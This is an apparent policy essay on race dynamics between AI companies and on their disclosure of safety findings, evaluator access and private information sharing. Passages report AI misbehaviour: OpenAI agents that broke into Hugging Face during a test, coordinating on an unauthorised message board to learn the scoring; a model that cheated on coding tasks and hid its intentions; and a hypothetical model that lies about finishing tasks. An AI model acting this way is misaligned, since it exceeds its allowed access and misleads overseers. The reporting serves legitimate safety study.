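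**1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))**

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 73% chance when m is 10. When m is low, cutting safety barely raises a state's chance of winning, so states mostly don't do it.

In the main numerical example, with high enmity, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own if m is below about 6, but more dangerous if m is higher. States that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less, while states that discover a narrow one compete harder, and the danger from narrow gaps grows with m.

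Accurate information about a rival sped up one past race and might have slowed others. The United States knew of the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then gave the American programme priority, and it launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race of the same years, the American air force wrongly believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think accurate information might have prevented that build-up. They also quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

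They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. The missile race is also an awkward example of secrecy, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in public about how many missiles his factories produced. He was exaggerating, and nobody could check. AI companies are similarly tempted to exaggerate to investors and recruits, so disclosing their position in the race may do little good unless an outsider can confirm it.

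A lead in AI doesn't look very decisive at present, because customers can switch when a rival releases a better model a few months later. That could change if a company's AI sped up its own research enough for a small lead to keep growing. On this model of a race, disclosing positions would be fairly safe now and become more dangerous as that point approached. OpenAI's rush to solve the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of Anthropic's success is a harmless example of a company speeding up when it learns of a rival's progress.

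### Helping rivals catch up

Worries about publication usually concern methods. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) separates the effects of publication by how soon they arrive. In the short run, publishing existing work lets more people use it at almost no cost. Bostrom considers this a minor benefit because so much AI research was already public when he wrote.

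Bostrom finds the effect of openness on the speed of progress harder to predict over a period long enough for new research. A rule that made every developer publish might lead companies to do less research, because it would reduce their commercial reward, but it would also stop them from duplicating each other's work. He doesn't think there is a general answer to which effect is larger. He is somewhat more confident that a single developer choosing to be more open would speed up progress, since its choice wouldn't reduce anyone else's reward for research. He expects faster progress to be beneficial in the short and medium term, mostly for economic reasons.

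For the long run, he worries about what happens around the time very advanced AI arrives. Suppose the leading company is a year ahead and knows of a safety method that would take six months to apply. It can use the method and still finish first. But if published code and papers have brought its rivals to within a month, it would probably lose the race by using the method.

The same conclusion follows from the first model. If a published method raised the weaker team's capability from 0.5 to 1.2, the stronger team's safety level would fall from 1 to 0.3. The method would narrow the gap between the teams, whereas disclosing their positions would only show them how large it is.

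Bostrom thinks that openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals is probably good in both the short and the long run. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, divides information into technical (papers, data, code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, timelines) in its summary of his argument, and says he favours openness about strategic information. But Bostrom himself is less sure about openness about capability, which he lists as "possibly" among the things whose disclosure could tighten the race.

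The effect of a smaller gap can depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Publishing methods that help it catch up could therefore add to the danger. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of an earlier version of this work. A state that is far behind and dreads losing may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand.

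Leaders can also share their methods in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can find it worthwhile to keep this bargain without anyone enforcing it. But the leader has to be able to stop sharing if the other side cheats, and it can't withhold discoveries it has already published.

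### Three companies racing for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which companies would slow down by years if they all published every capability finding immediately.

The model covers three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, uses 5% for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of these choices. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

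A catastrophe at any of the companies ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a prize, commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Each company tries to maximise

**exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (P × p + W)**

H is the total danger from all three companies over the period, and exp(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the number of months the company takes. The company discounts later income at a rate r of 0.25% a month. P is the size of the prize, p is the company's chance of winning it, and W is what the company is worth without it. In the main scenario, spending more on research shortens T and raises p, but also raises H.

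A racing company that arrives a month earlier gains about 2.75% in expected value, 0.25% from getting its income sooner and 2.5% from its better chance of the prize. If it waits a month instead, it makes only its own work safer, so H falls by only a third as much as it would if all three companies waited. Waiting is therefore worthwhile to the company only if a month's delay by all three would reduce H by at least 0.0825, three times 0.0275.

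If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, a month's delay no longer affects who wins, and it makes all three companies safer. They would accept the delay in exchange for a reduction in H of only 0.0025, one thirty-third of what a racing company requires.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
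| Racing, but a lottery decides who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Capability research almost stops under the unlimited common rule, but the period still ends in less than six years because each company would by then have nearly 3,000 times its initial computing power.

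One company acting alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The model therefore calculates how much companies would slow down under other arrangements if the scenario were right, but can't show that they race this fast.

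A 75% chance of catastrophe is a very high starting assumption. Gan also tries 25%, and the arrival-date formula then gives about 48 months under a common rule instead of 69. Below roughly 12%, companies would not choose the 50% share however strong the contest, so the scenario is no longer consistent. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%, though those figures don't assume that everyone goes at full speed.

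The assumption that safety knowledge grows with time is just as important. If companies learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only make the dangerous period longer. Companies would then not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### If every finding were public at once

In Gan's Proposition 3, all three companies publish every capability finding immediately, instead of keeping their findings to themselves as in the cases so far. They then work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability together, at a speed that depends on the average of their research shares.

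Now a company that spends more on research brings forward its rivals' arrival as much as its own. Its chance of the prize stays at one third whatever it spends, so it no longer gains 2.5% from a month's lead, only 0.25% from earlier income. If it spends less, the shared work slows, everyone becomes safer, and the other two can't pull ahead. Each company therefore accepts a month's delay on the same terms as under the common rule, and the period lasts 69 months without any order to slow down.

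In Gan's scenario, companies stop paying for most of the research that their rivals would get free. This is the commercial argument for secrecy, but here the drop in research is good because rapid research is so dangerous. A reader who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could take the same result as a reason not to force companies to publish.

Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of this ideal. First, it can come late. A six-month embargo like the one reported at DeepMind could leave the discoverer up to six months ahead, which with Gan's numbers would raise its chance of the prize from 33% to about 44%. Second, companies can keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, foreign companies, which the model leaves out, can read what the others publish while keeping their own findings secret.

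Another difficulty is that Gan gives every company the same computing power, while real companies can buy more. Even if they all had the same methods, a company could still get ahead by building a larger data centre. If Mertens and colleagues are even roughly right about how much computing power matters at the frontier, most of the competition would remain after every method was published, and companies might use the money they saved on research to buy chips.

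### Catching a rival that speeds up

In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Gan, each side chooses once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time in response to each other. The paper, written after Dario Amodei and other company leaders had called for slower development, examines when companies that care only about profit would slow down without being told to.

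In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. "Racing" means going at top speed, and "pacing" means advancing together exactly as fast as safety research does.

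When the risk from racing is low, the companies can't sustain pacing, because either one would do better by speeding up. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, so two companies could race even though both would prefer to slow down.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. In a simple case, the risk is constant once capabilities pass the safety level, and a company's profit rises at a rate of 2 with its own progress and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, pacing is stable only when the risk is at least 0.5, so at a risk of 0.45 they race. If safety research advances at 80% of top speed, permanent racing is stable only up to a risk of 0.4, so at 0.45 pacing is stable but permanent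 racing isn't. This gives some support to selective disclosure, if publishing safety research speeds it up for everyone.

Fudenberg and Koh then consider what happens when companies can hide their progress. Suppose a company's internal model stays hidden until release, six months after the company builds it. A company that had agreed to pace could race for those six months before its rival noticed. If safety research, and therefore the pacing rival, advances at half of top speed, the racing company would gain a lead equal to three months' work at top speed. The rival could then race too, but couldn't catch up. In the middle range of risk, companies therefore keep pacing only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh's model isn't fitted to real companies, so it doesn't give that limit in months.

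As a remedy, they suggest placing an independent evaluator, such as METR, inside the company to track its internal progress. The evaluator would only need to reveal how capable the unreleased models are, not how the company built them. OpenAI can ask its evaluators to remove confidential details from their reports, but this needn't undermine the remedy as long as the reports still give the capability level and rivals hear of it quickly and believe it.

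Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about rivals' positions in a race can add to the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps companies hold back. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep choosing, so each can threaten to speed up if the other does, and that threat can stop either from starting. Their version seems closer to the present, because AI companies now release models every few months. It would fit less well near the end of a race, when a company that learned of a rival's lead might have no time left to respond.

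### Why the answers differ

Predictions conflict most sharply when no company has better methods than another, as would be the case under complete publication. In Gan's model, companies with equal knowledge slow to the coordinated pace, but in Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, two equally capable teams with any enmity at all cut their safety to zero.

The reason is that Armstrong's teams can still win by being careless, whereas Gan fixes safety spending at 5% and lets only shared research decide when a company arrives. If real companies published every finding, they might stop racing to discover methods and race to deploy them instead, for instance by testing less before release. Gan's result is therefore most believable if some other rule stops companies from gaining time by cutting safety.

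Partial publication could be worse than either complete secrecy or complete publication. A company with a long lead, protected by secrecy, can use some of that time to work on safety. Complete publication, at least in Gan's model, leaves no lead to compete for. If companies publish most of their methods but hold back the best few, the gaps between them shrink while they still have a lead to compete for. The industry is already roughly in this position, since unpublished methods still tend to reach a company's main rivals within months.

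The effect of publication also depends on whether companies can keep their findings from a particular rival. Three American companies could share findings only with each other, which would remove much of the competition among them without giving their methods to foreign rivals. But some of those methods would leak through suppliers and employees who are hired away, and the three would still have a reason to race against everyone else. Publishing openly avoids the need to keep findings within a group, but it lets a foreign company add everyone else's findings to its own secret ones and get ahead. The companies that publish would then have good reason to stop.

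Some of these disagreements are about measurable facts. Sales figures from the months after each major release would show how many customers a month's lead wins and how long they stay. This would help estimate how decisive a lead is and check Gan's assumption that a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of the prize by about 2.5. Records of how long companies test models before release would show whether they cut testing when a rival is close, as Armstrong and colleagues' model implies. Monthly figures for how companies divide their computing power would be the best check on Proposition 3. If Gan is right, a company should spend less on capability research that it knows its rivals will see immediately, and should not simply move the money into work it can keep private.

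The existing evidence is hard to use because companies choose when to disclose. OpenAI published its pretraining scores when they were impressive, so if competitors speed up afterwards, they may be reacting to OpenAI's progress and not to the publication. DeepSeek's R1 paper has a further problem. It revealed a method and DeepSeek's position together, so their effects are hard to separate. Disclosures through leaks, court orders or legal deadlines would be better evidence because the company doesn't choose the date. Fudenberg and Koh's argument could be tested by comparing companies before and after evaluators start reporting on their internal models, though this could mislead if the companies that let evaluators in were already willing to slow down.

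## What companies do with their own safety findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have both favoured some form of selective disclosure. Both have published a good deal about the faults of their own models, but they and Google DeepMind have also withheld some safety work. The evidence on what they withheld comes mostly from former employees, journalists and a few evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

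### What they have shared

On the same day in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's public models that summer. Each company relaxed some external safeguards so the other could test the model itself. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one factual accuracy test, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse, though o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better.

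Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to reveal how it trained its models, so each lost almost none of its lead. The companies were not on friendly terms. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

Publishing together probably also reduced C, the cost of embarrassment, liability or misuse. If only one company admits that its model helps with misuse, it may lose customers to a rival whose model does the same. If both publish, customers can see that both models have faults. The scores are hard to compare, because each company designed its tests with its own models in mind.

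In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations published a joint paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. They warned that new training methods could make this monitoring useless, and asked developers to measure how well it works and consider the results when deciding how to train a model. The paper was mainly a warning and a research agenda, so the companies gave up little by publishing it. OpenAI had disclosed more that March, when it published experiments in which one of its models cheated on coding tasks and learned to hide its intentions after it was penalised in training for revealing them.

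*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, mostly collects evidence of secrecy, but it also lists examples of openness. One is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, then learns from the results. It is better evidence for selective disclosure than the joint warning because a rival could use it to improve a chatbot. But Anthropic published it in December 2022, a few months before it started selling Claude, when it had less to lose than it would now.

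Reports published in August 2026 disclosed a much more damaging incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published its own account and let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish theirs. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board. It thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

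OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders describe this. But Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could at most have hidden its part in an event that people were already investigating. A finding nobody else knows about is a harder test of a company's willingness to share.

### What employees say stays inside

The forum post reports what current and former employees said about unpublished safety work, along with what others had written. The accounts of OpenAI conflict. In a July 2025 account of his time there, Calvin French-Owen wrote that many people worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, and that OpenAI didn't publish most of this work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's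 survival. He added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure.

Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. An unnamed former policy researcher said that the number of approvals had grown and that it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. But a former employee said that the Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, had mostly been free to publish.

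French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because they were describing different work. As an invented example, if OpenAI published 18 of the 90 projects on practical safeguards and eight of the ten on existential risk that it finished in a year, it would have published most of its research on existential risk but only 26% of its safety research overall.

Two Anthropic employees gave a more favourable account. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if that hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the usefulness of a paper against the work of writing it.

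These accounts don't establish that Anthropic is more open than OpenAI. Both Anthropic accounts came from employees, while four of the five OpenAI accounts came from former employees. Employees who stay may be more satisfied, or more careful about what they say. The post's author is confident that frontier developers keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and thinks ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most of it.

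The most specific allegation came in April 2025, when a Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper revealing vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company didn't block papers on security flaws, and routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix them. Both spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind suppressed the paper or handled it like any other security report.

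If the employee's account is right, DeepMind was avoiding a quarrel rather than protecting a lead, since the faults were in a competitor's product. The harm to ChatGPT's users would then depend largely on whether DeepMind told OpenAI about them privately.

### Late and thin safety reports

Some companies publish their safety test results only after people have started using the model. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. It had called the March release a "preview" and promised the detailed report for the final version, but anyone could use the preview.

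In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking promises made at an international summit the year before. Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had helped test them. The lawmakers complained that the first model card for Gemini 2.5 had no real detail on outside tests and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government agencies had been involved. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

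Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, according to Nolan. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. But a few months later, Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 was among the models most likely to help with misuse, so a model can have faults that customers should know about even if it isn't its company's most capable.

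### What outside evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators can see findings that a company won't publish, but the company decides what access they get and often has some say over their reports. In September 2026 Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

In private, both companies seem at first to have negotiated for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said the companies were still seeking this control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract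 that let a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was only removing confidential information from reports, not seeking approval over their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

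Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received Anthropic hardware and office space. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

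Most evaluators don't get these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three levels of access, with METR the only evaluator at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level can also publish without approval, but those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. So Reuters' sources were at least partly right about the control Anthropic wanted.

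METR can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. This is valuable because readers can allow for missing evidence only if they know it is missing.

METR used a similar right in November 2026, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and most of the METR staff involved judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

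Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

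The redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its October promise. McCandlish said the assessment had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's later reports, under the narrower terms, will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps that promise.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, draws on a private version of the company's August report. The evaluator agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

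The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was also plausible. If Brinsa's account is right, readers of the public version would have thought the company more certain than it was.

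Redactions had usually mattered less. METR (2025) found that the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk were justified on balance and accurately marked. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had left out of its report on its GPT-5 evaluation, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

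The subject probably explains the difference. METR can discuss whether a model would sabotage its developer's work without revealing how the company trained it, but it can't say much about what is speeding up research without describing the research. The evidence outsiders need to judge the danger of faster research is also what a rival would most like to read.

Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They ended up spending six, over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that when drafting and redacting the report, they considered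 the risk that developers would stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for access. There is some evidence that they can criticise a company and keep their access. METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies have provided free use of their models. One evaluator's good experience with one company doesn't show that others could do the same, especially as smaller evaluators have less public standing to protect them.

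### What counts of papers can measure

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It found 80 papers relevant to safety, sorted them into nine approaches, and added two approaches that appeared only in work from outside the companies.

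They also considered how much incentive companies have to do each kind of research. Three areas had few or no papers and weak incentives: training models to misbehave so that researchers can study them, preventing harm from interactions between AI systems, and building systems that are safe by design, for example with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. In the Hugging Face incident two years later, interacting AI systems caused harm.

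*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability papers made up about 15% of the companies' output (383 of 2,540) and 12% of the universities' (795 of 6,899).

The companies focused increasingly on alignment and testing models before release, and less on problems such as bias. Only 4% of their papers covered high-stakes topics such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, or errors that could make a company liable. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have a financial reason not to study or publicise harm from their own products.

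That may be true, but the universities' figure was only 6%. University researchers don't have a chatbot business to protect, so secrecy can't be the main reason they neglect these subjects. Strauss and colleagues suggest instead that outsiders can't study them because they can't see the records companies hold of how people use their products.

The counts have other limits. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies report much of their safety testing. They used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help classify the papers, and searched for keywords to find those on high-stakes subjects. Their main database contained no Anthropic papers, so they took these from the company's website. They didn't do the same for Meta, so they probably undercounted its research.

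Even a perfect count couldn't show how much research companies withhold. The number of published papers is

**published papers = finished projects × share published**

and outsiders see only the left side. The 80 papers in Delaney and Guest's study could be 80 out of 100 finished projects, or 80 out of 800. If a company finished twice as many safety projects and published half as large a share, its count wouldn't change. An absence of papers on a subject could mean that the company hid the work or that nobody did any.

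In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) examined the works cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 papers on attacking AI systems and 518 on defending them. He argues that researchers should get more credit for defences, but notes that companies may use defences they never describe in public, so the literature can make defence look more neglected than it is.

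In medicine, a regulator's records revealed selective reporting that nobody could have found by counting journal articles. Drug companies had to register their antidepressant trials with the American drug regulator if they wanted to use them to win approval. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 registered trials with what had appeared in medical journals. Of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive, 37 had been published. Of the other 36, 22 had not been published, and 11 had been published in a form that made the results look positive.

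There is no public list of safety projects inside AI companies. An evaluator with employee-like access could start by listing the projects finished in one quarter and checking a year later which had been published. The evaluator would still have to judge how important each project was, since one withheld finding about a dangerous fault could matter more than 50 minor ones.

Papers also leave out what companies tell each other privately. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, drafted it. So a finding that never appears in public may still have reached other developers. According to the forum post, though, the public description of the agreement doesn't mention sharing ways to reduce these dangers.

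### When safety is the product

Companies developing self-driving cars treat safety knowledge much as AI companies treat training methods. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with crash and near-crash records at such companies. Other companies could use these records to prevent similar accidents. A car's vision system can fail badly in situations that were rare in its training data, and no single company's cars encounter all of them.

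The companies share little beyond what the law requires, which may be only the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. Sandhaus and colleagues found that incentives were a bigger problem than tools for sharing data. The records take a lot of money and skill to prepare, and they can reveal how a company builds and trains its models. Sharing them was politically difficult even inside a company. Interviewees, one of whom called the data "the new gold", saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

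Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and they are better evidence of what employees think than of why managers decide as they do. The industries also differ. A company must persuade regulators that a driverless car is safe enough before putting it on the road, and passengers care a great deal about crashes, so safety research can determine whether the company has anything to sell. Most chatbots have faced no such test, so V, the value of a month's lead, has usually been lower for AI safety research.

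If AI developers also had to prove their models were safe before selling them, V would rise and they would have more reason to keep their methods secret. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this can happen without a law, because a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating what the public needs from what a company can keep secret. For example, companies could describe dangerous road situations on a shared platform without revealing the models that handle them. An AI company could similarly publish a test for a fault and withhold the training method that fixes it.

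### Why companies hold findings back

Five reasons could explain why a company doesn't publish a safety finding. The table shows which findings each reason would mostly affect and when a company with only that reason for secrecy could be expected to publish.

| Reason | Findings most affected | When the company might publish |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Small engineering improvements | When a short note is enough |
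| Misuse | Ways around safeguards | After a repair |
| Embarrassment | Unsolved faults in its own models | After a fix, or together with rivals |
| Legal exposure | Evidence that it knew about a harm | After the legal risk has passed, if ever |
| Advantage | Methods that make a product better | After rivals have found them |

The publication rule leaves out the effort of writing a paper. If four researchers who each cost $1 million a year spent six weeks on one, it would cost about $460,000. That is worth spending on a paper that brings in $20 million of recruitment and reputation, but not on a small improvement worth $100,000. Effort could therefore explain why most unpublished projects stay unpublished, but not why important ones do. It is also a weak excuse for not disclosing a serious fault, which a company could describe in a two-page note.

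The risk of misuse can justify withholding the details of how to bypass safeguards, but it doesn't usually justify hiding that the weakness exists. A less familiar concern is that future models will train on published research about misbehaving AI and learn to behave the same way. Developers can remove such papers from their training data, so this seems a poor reason not to publish them.

The complaint that OpenAI made it harder to publish a problem without a solution is consistent with a wish to avoid embarrassment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company discovers that its model sometimes lies about having finished a task. Publishing would bring $2 million in reputation among researchers and help no rival, but would cost $10 million in lost sales, so the company withholds the finding. Once it has fixed the fault, the expected loss falls to $0.5 million and it publishes. Other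 developers may have the same fault in their models, but they learn about it only after the first company has fixed its own.

A company might also find a safety method that works but is too expensive to use. If it published the method, people could ask why its own models didn't have it. The forum post lists this as a possible motive for not publishing but gives no known case.

The best evidence that companies withhold safety findings for competitive advantage comes from cases where those findings overlap with capability research, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The forum post suggests that companies might also hoard ordinary safety methods so that they could comply faster than their rivals if laws or customers became more demanding. This is plausible and resembles what the car companies do, but nobody has produced a clear example from an AI company.

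The evidence on legal exposure is the thinnest, partly because companies rarely discuss it. Strauss and colleagues warn that releasing records of how AI products behave could expose a company to lawsuits. In 2021, for example, a former employee leaked Facebook's internal research on the harm Instagram might do to teenagers, and two years later dozens of American states sued the company, by then called Meta, citing its own research. A company that fears such a lawsuit may decide not to research the harm its products do, and then even an evaluator with full access would have no study to find.

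## Measures that could change what companies publish

Governments, funders and the companies themselves could remove some of the reasons for withholding safety findings. Under the publication rule, a company publishes when B + R exceeds L × V + C. A measure can increase what the company gains by publishing, reduce what it loses, or add a penalty for not publishing. Companies can formally comply with most of these measures while telling outsiders very little.

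### Private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit, supported by leading developers, that works on safety and security. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the member firms signed its information-sharing agreement, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published in March 2025.

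The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share with each other. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data. The second is threats, including who is trying to break into a model and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

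Private sharing mainly lowers C, because a company that tells five rivals how to get past its safeguards hasn't told criminals or its own customers. It lowers L very little, because those rivals are the readers best able to use a valuable method. The agreement therefore suits jailbreaks, which don't help anyone build a better model, much better than it suits a training method that reduces cheating. A private warning also does little for the company's reputation, though the company can hope for useful warnings in return, as the steel engineers did.

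The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which might include methods that other companies could adopt. But Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details about how the sharing works are public. Outsiders don't know how many findings the companies have exchanged or whether anyone changed a model as a result. Because sharing is voluntary, a member could pass on minor jailbreaks and keep its important findings to itself.

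The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation of their models. This is partly safety work, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it is as much about protecting the companies' trade secrets and their lead.

The main objection to private sharing is that universities, smaller developers and the public learn nothing. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for deciding who sees the results of biological safety tests, with some for the public, some for trusted experts and some that stay private. Members could go further and set a date for publishing each warning once they had fixed the fault, as security researchers do.

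### What competition law allows

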